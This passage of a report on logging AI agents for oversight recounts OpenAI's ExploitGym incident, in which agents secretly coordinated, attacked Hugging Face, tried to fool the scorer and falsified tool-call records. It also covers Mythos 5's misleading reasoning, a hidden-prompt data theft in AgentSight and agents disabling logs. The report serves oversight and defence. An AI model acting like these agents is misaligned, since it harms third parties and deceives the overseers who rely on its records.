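Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks unless the two sides extend it. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported on the wider access in October. METR's next publication about Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was on a different subject. It relied solely on the company's internal risk report and was written without the wider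 access. By early December 2026, METR appeared to have published no findings on the Claude incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the OpenAI case, getting the answer was not the same as getting a passing score. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to capture a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

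Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why the agents acted as they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a METR contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators concluded that most agents were more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing answers, which is the obvious explanation because Hugging Face hosted records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. The best evidence is that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they had no way past that check.

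Many agents were also sure that their task couldn't be solved as intended. They were often right, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be. An agent with an impossible task would gain little from someone else's solution, but could still benefit from knowing how to fool the scorer. By the day before the attack, most of the traffic on the message board was about ways to fool it.

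The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' commands would have wrongly concluded that they didn't care about passing, because they attacked another company while holding a passing answer. The explanation for the attack depends on what the agents believed, which was recorded in their reasoning and messages.

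### How firm the count of motives is

The investigators also had AI readers label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could receive several labels.

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
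| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 does little to distinguish the two main explanations. When asked for each agent's primary motive, the AI readers chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they note that an agent may have wanted transcripts to learn about the scorer. The labels also describe agents that joined an attack already under way, whose reasons may differ from those of the few that started it. The agents' possession of the flag is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

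Neither explanation covers everything the agents did. Some ended their own runs or risked failing their tasks in experiments that could benefit only others. One agent with a large remaining budget was persuaded to submit early so that the rest could learn about the scorer. It reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

Such agents may have cared about the group's success, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, but the investigation's terms excluded the effects of training. The transcripts do rule out the excuse that the agents didn't know the task's limits. The instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and they often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. One noted that the attack was out of scope,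 then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

### The transcripts and the message board

The investigators had two main records. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The other was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

Wijk and colleagues needed both the transcripts and the messages on the board to estimate how much was missing from either record. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts included slightly more than 90% of that activity.

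OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection is a poor basis for estimating how common a motive was, because it favours agents that attacked over those that saw the message board but did not attack. The later, larger set came from a search for any contact with the board.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had been reset, and an unknown share ended early. Agents also communicated in places that the copy didn't cover. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but can't rule it out.

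The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. Timing matters for identifying motives because an agent that planned an attack before reading the board is different from one that read an assignment and followed it. The estimates weren't reliable enough to settle every such question. One event appeared to predate the board, probably because of an error in the estimated time or in the order of the transcript.

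### Altered records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool-call records that the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler changes and found none, but a successful alteration might leave no trace. Agents also tried to edit earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success in the period under study.

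In their reasoning, the agents described these efforts as a way to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people. This distinction should only partly reassure overseers, because a record falsified to deceive a scorer misleads a human reader just as well.

The agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning text, although it openly described the cheating. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning. If so, this is some evidence that keeping a field out of training helps preserve its value as a record.

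An overseer who had decided in advance to trust only the commands or only the reasoning would have been wrong in one of the two incidents. Mythos 5's commands were an accurate record, but its reasoning was misleading. Some of the OpenAI agents falsified the record of their commands, although the agents wrote candidly about their aims.

### The reliance on AI readers

No human team could have read the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They also made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

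The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Anthropic's monitor similarly accepted Mythos 5's account of its situation. The problem may be worse here, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

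This weakens some conclusions more than others. A person can verify from a few messages that the agents had the correct flags and withheld them. But the claim that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans depends on AI readers having searched every transcript and missed nothing important.

### Which missing record would have helped most

For the OpenAI agents, the most useful addition would have been access to the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. With the model, the investigators could have restarted agents just before they joined the attack and added one sentence saying that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that wanted a passing score should then submit its flag and stop, while one that wanted to help the group or was just exploring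 would have reason to carry on. More transcripts could not replace this test, because every agent on the board had been exposed to the same false belief about the scorer.

Exact times for each action would have been the most useful record for identifying motives, because they would have shown who influenced whom. A second copy of the tool calls, kept where the agents couldn't reach it, would have settled how much they had falsified.

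Anthropic had the models, the transcripts and the activations, but it could not rerun the incidents under their original conditions. With a saved copy of the test environment and the replies from outside websites, the researchers could have restarted Mythos 5 before its first harmful step and relied less on another model to invent what followed. The saved record would still have been incomplete, because a restarted model may take a step for which no reply was saved.

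A simpler record would have helped Anthropic find the incidents sooner. If the test software had kept a separate list of the outside addresses each run contacted, the first search could have started from that list. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases of similar severity.

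## What agent logging tools and rules record today

Software developers already use a standard kind of record, called a trace, to capture what happens inside a complicated program. A trace divides the work into spans. Each span covers one operation and stores when the operation began and ended, whether it failed, and which larger operation it belonged to. In a trace of an agent's run, one span might cover the whole task, with smaller spans inside it for each language model call and tool use.

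OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the fields in these spans so that different products can read the same log. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. Both leave the content of a run out of the log by default.

| Operation | Normally stored, if available | Stored only if someone turns it on |
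|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, settings such as temperature, why the model stopped | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call | Arguments and result |
| Document search | Identifier of the data source | Query and documents found |
| Agent run | Agent's name, identifier and version, conversation identifier | System instructions and messages |

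OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for this default: content is expensive to store, regulations may restrict it, and engineers who are allowed to see timings often should not read users' messages.

The default is sensible for finding out why a program is slow, but it removes most of the evidence about goals. If the coding agent opens the grading script through a general-purpose shell tool, the default trace shows only that the agent used the shell for a fifth of a second without an error. The trace would look the same if the agent had listed a folder. It has a span for every action but lacks the 0.21 bits that a file log would have provided.

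### Gaps that remain with content switched on

The field for a tool's result is meant for successful calls. When a call fails, the standard error field holds a short category such as "timeout", so an overseer should check that the software also keeps the full message, which can matter a great deal. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour. AgentHarm's error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", and researchers discovered only later that this could have revealed to the model that it was in a test.

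Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save space. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span starts, so that the software can use them to decide whether to keep it. They include the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server's address, none of which depends on what the agent does later. Keeping only failed runs would be worse for the overseer of the coding agent, because it would discard the runs in which a grade-seeking agent succeeds. OpenTelemetry does allow separate code to upload the content of every call, whether or not the trace is kept.

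OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The newer conventions add operations for planning and memory, but capturing content is still optional. Greptime (2026), a database company, says that developers also have to turn on the capture of prompts and answers in OpenTelemetry's software for recording calls to OpenAI's models.

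Other tools use different field names. A post on Vercel's community forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, complains that the company's AI development kit stores prompts, answers and tool lists under its own names, so outside analysis tools can't find them without an adapter. An overseer's search can therefore return nothing even when the right evidence is stored.

TinyFish points out that the conventions also omit more basic information. They identify which version of an agent ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. Without a record of those constraints, an overseer can't tell whether an agent ignored a prohibition or never received it.

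### What an agent writes and what the computer does

Suppose the coding agent writes a program and runs it. The trace may record only one successful tool call, even though the program opens forty files, starts two other programs and contacts a server. The operating system can record all of these events, but its log contains nothing about why the agent wrote the program.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of record without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. One program reads the messages between the agent and its language model where the encryption library on the agent's machine handles them in plain text. Another records when the agent, or any program it started, opens a file, makes a network connection or launches another program.

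The tool then links the messages to the events in three ways. It traces each program back to the agent that started it, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with those in the events. A second language model checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

In the first of the researchers' three cases, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led it to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered everything from the web page to the transfer. The second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task. Because the record includes the hidden prompt, it would help an overseer distinguish an agent that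 wants the data from one that is following instructions planted by someone else.

In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments. The combined record showed that it got the same error each time and didn't correct its mistake, so an overseer needn't suppose that it wanted to use up resources. In the third, the merged record of six coding agents working on one project contained 3,153 events. It showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked, which an overseer might otherwise have mistaken for reluctance to do the work.

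Recording system events with AgentSight slowed the agent by 3.4% when studying a code repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without, and the slowdown in the coding task was about one second in 23, so some of the measured difference may be chance. The slowdown seems too small to justify not recording system events.

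The case studies are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and don't report how often the second model raises an alarm about innocent runs. They also use "intent" to mean only the text that passes between the agent and the model. If a grade-seeking agent opens the grading script and writes that it is checking the output format, its words and actions agree, so linking them reveals nothing wrong. AgentSight is therefore most useful when an agent's text leaves out what it does, and much less useful when the text gives a false reason for it.

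### What developers should keep for investigators

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what evidence is needed to identify each possible cause of an incident. A cause may lie in how developers built the agent, in the situation it faced, or in an error it made while observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Users' prompts and web pages mostly help identify problems in the situation, while system prompts and change logs help identify problems in the design. Reasoning text, the agent's outputs and actions, and the times and identifiers attached to them help identify all three kinds of cause.

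Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Nobody can tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They say that to find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defences. The right fix depends on which happened, since better labelling of outside text would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

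They recommend that developers keep:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every other component, including the code that assembles prompts and the filters that check outputs
- times, the versions of the model and other components, and anonymised user and session identifiers
- a change log for each model version, covering its training and the surrounding software
- what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, and how it got access
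- the state of the tool before, during and after its use

A record of an agent's browser activity may consist of screenshots of each page, which don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Change logs matter because a small edit can affect many conversations at once. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a political claim about South Africa in unrelated discussions. Someone who had only the conversations might have looked for the cause in the model's training.

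Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under these agreements, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies for them.

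These recommendations are based on argument and on practice in fields such as aviation. The researchers didn't test whether this information helps investigators identify causes more accurately. They also don't try to infer goals, because they use errors to describe an agent's behaviour without making any claim about its mental state. But their list includes most of what an overseer would need to compare hypotheses about an agent's goals, especially the information about what the agent could have known and done.

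### Reading a large log without fooling oneself

Researchers search large logs with scanners, which are programs or language models that look for a pattern. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether models were doing badly on hacking exercises because they refused to take part, so they searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search missed clear refusals because the models phrased them in so many different ways. The researchers replaced it with a language model and a written definition of each kind of refusal.

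Language models used as scanners make other errors. Some start solving the task in the transcript instead of assessing it, lose track of material in the middle of long texts, or report content that isn't there. They may also favour longer answers or answers from similar models. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the lines it relies on, and checking a sample of its results against human judgements. The sample should include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, so that reviewers can find what it missed.

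A scanner's errors reduce the value of a field. In the earlier invented example, a grade-seeking agent mentions the grader in 40% of runs and an honest one in 2%, so a mention multiplies the odds of grade-seeking by 20. If a scanner catches 90% of real mentions and wrongly reports a mention in 5% of the other runs, it will flag 39% of the grade-seeking agent's runs and 6.7% of the honest agent's. A flag then multiplies the odds by only 5.8, and an overseer who still uses 20 will be far too confident.

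Removing incomplete runs, a common step in cleaning logs, also needs care. Dubois and colleagues do this before the analysis in their example, which is reasonable when measuring ability. For inferring goals, it may be best to read those runs first, since an agent may have ended a run early by giving up, refusing or breaking its environment.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show that benchmark scores alone can mislead. They studied 13 models on the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Using logs, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine where the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. The models' average rate of passing a task five times in a row was 20.8% on all 50 tasks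 and 40.0% on the 25 without these faults.

Some of that increase might come from the researchers starting their search for faults with tasks that nearly every agent failed, but they checked each one by hand. An agent's failure on a task with a wrong answer key shows nothing about its aims. The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a persistent customer talk it into breaking the airline's policy.

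Kirgis and colleagues say that a log should include the full instructions, the agent's steps, and the grader's input, rules and decision. To classify an action as cheating, an analyst has to know what the instructions allowed. They also match the standard of proof to the question. When looking for rare, serious acts, such as deleting a database, people can check each alarm by hand, so the scanner should above all avoid missing cases. To establish what causes a behaviour, researchers need to control both false positives and false negatives, and usually need to run an experiment.

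AI companies use similar scanners to monitor their internal agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines systems in which one model reviews transcripts after the fact and passes suspicious ones to people. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies GovAI found that have published information about such monitoring, test their monitors with invented transcripts of attacks. Anthropic reports how many of these the monitor flags, but not how many then pass through later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence that the monitor works if employees notice only obvious cases.

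The missing figures could change the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 95% of attacks, 70% of the flagged transcripts reach a person, and that person recognises 80% of the attacks in them. The company then catches 48% of attacks, although it could truthfully report that its monitor flags 95%. GovAI recommends that companies report each of these stages, as well as the delay before detection. The logs must last at least as long as that delay.

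### The legal minimum in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and safety components of some regulated products. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for the records: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

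The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can override this. According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

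None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The amendment (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) does not change the wording of the three articles, but it lets the European Commission limit several obligations, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

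The amendment also requires the Commission to request technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. Separately, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

The law is meant to make systems traceable and their risks easier to monitor, not to tell goals apart. Article 12 does not mention reasoning text, the alternatives open to a system, or the exact model version. One could argue that providers must still record whatever would reveal a harmful goal, because an agent with such a goal presents a risk, but a provider could reasonably read the article as requiring much less. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since Anthropic took longer than that to find its January incident.

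### Which fields could separate which goals

The table applies the evidence so far to eight kinds of record. The entries on tools refer mainly to the OpenTelemetry conventions, and individual products may store more.

| Field | Goal hypotheses it could separate | Cost | Do common tools store it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact context at every model call | Wants the grade, or was told to maximise it | Large if stored naively, and full of private data | Fields exist but are off by default; software may shorten the messages |
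| Available alternatives: tools, permissions, ways to stop | Prefers to break a rule, or had no permitted way to finish | Small, if stored once per version | Tool definitions are off by default; permissions and authorisation have no standard place |
| Tool results and errors | Ignored a warning, or never received one | Often large; may contain passwords | Results are off by default; full error messages may be missing |
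| Reasoning text | Opened the grading script to check a format, or to find a way to pass | Small to store, but sensitive and sometimes misleading | Only if the provider supplies it and content capture is on |
| Memory changes | Formed an aim in this task, or acted on a note from an earlier one | Small, if only the changes are stored | The newer conventions cover memory operations, but support varies |
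| Messages between agents | Pursued its own aim, or carried out another agent's request | Moderate; needs identifiers that work across agents | Direct calls can appear as spans; messages left in files or on websites are easily lost |
| Model version | Has a different aim since an update, or met a different situation | Negligible | The model's name usually is; the exact weights behind it may not be identifiable |
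| Saved restart points | Made an honest mistake, or would have acted the same way knowing the truth | High, because they need a copy of the environment | No, they need separate software |

Recording the exact context of every model call takes much less storage if each message is saved only once. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 100 calls adds 2,000 tokens, saving the full context every time means storing 10.1 million tokens. Saving each message once, with a list of the messages that went into each call, takes about 200,000 tokens plus the lists. For large or sensitive logs, OpenTelemetry recommends putting content in separate storage and leaving only references in the trace, which makes this possible.

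An overseer who can add only a few fields should probably begin with the model version, the permissions and the changes to memory, which take few resources to record and are hard to reconstruct later. Exact context and tool results come next. They take more resources to record, but an action is often uninformative without them. Restart points could be limited to moments before actions that are difficult to reverse, such as sending data outside the company. This order is a judgement based on the resource demands and cases above; nobody has measured how much each field adds in a working company.

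### Privacy and secrets

A log that is useful for inferring an agent's goals is also worth stealing, because users' messages contain personal details, and commands and tool results may contain passwords or keys to other systems. Tools like AgentSight increase the risk because they make plain-text copies of messages that are encrypted in transit.

Deleting sensitive content from a log protects people but can also remove details the overseer needs. If the log shows only that the agent read something private and sent something private, the overseer can't tell whether the agent uploaded a customer's database or returned a document to its owner. A better method is to replace each secret with a random label and use the same label wherever that secret appears. The overseer can then follow a password from a file to an outside server without learning the password. Software won't recognise every secret,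 though, and the surrounding entries may still identify a person.

Restricting access to logs can protect information that labels can't. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs on request. Kirgis and colleagues likewise propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to anonymised transcripts. A company could let its engineers read timings and errors freely, require a second person's approval to open content, and record who opened it. It could also delete routine content early and keep a random sample for longer, as long as it suspends deletion when an investigation begins.

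### Storage the agent can't write to

The OpenTelemetry conventions standardise what a log contains but leave its protection to each company. The logging code often runs inside the same program as the agent. An agent that can run commands with that program's permissions might stop the logging code, change its settings or edit entries before they leave the machine.

The usual defence is to send each entry at once to a separate system that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. The agent's machine should hold no password that would allow anything more. Numbering the entries exposes gaps. To expose edits, the receiving system can store with each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data:

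hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

Because each hash depends on the one before, changing an old entry alters every later hash. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a place that someone else controls.

This protects only records that have already arrived. If an agent falsifies a tool's output before the software logs it, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the store will preserve the false version. The overseer needs a second record from a place the agent doesn't control. For a program running on the agent's machine, that could be a log kept by the operating system. An agent with administrator rights might be able to disable that log, so it is safer to run the agent in a virtual machine and record its activity from outside it. For a web service or a grading server, the service's own log of requests and replies can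 serve as the second record. The overseer can then compare the two records automatically and read the runs where they differ.
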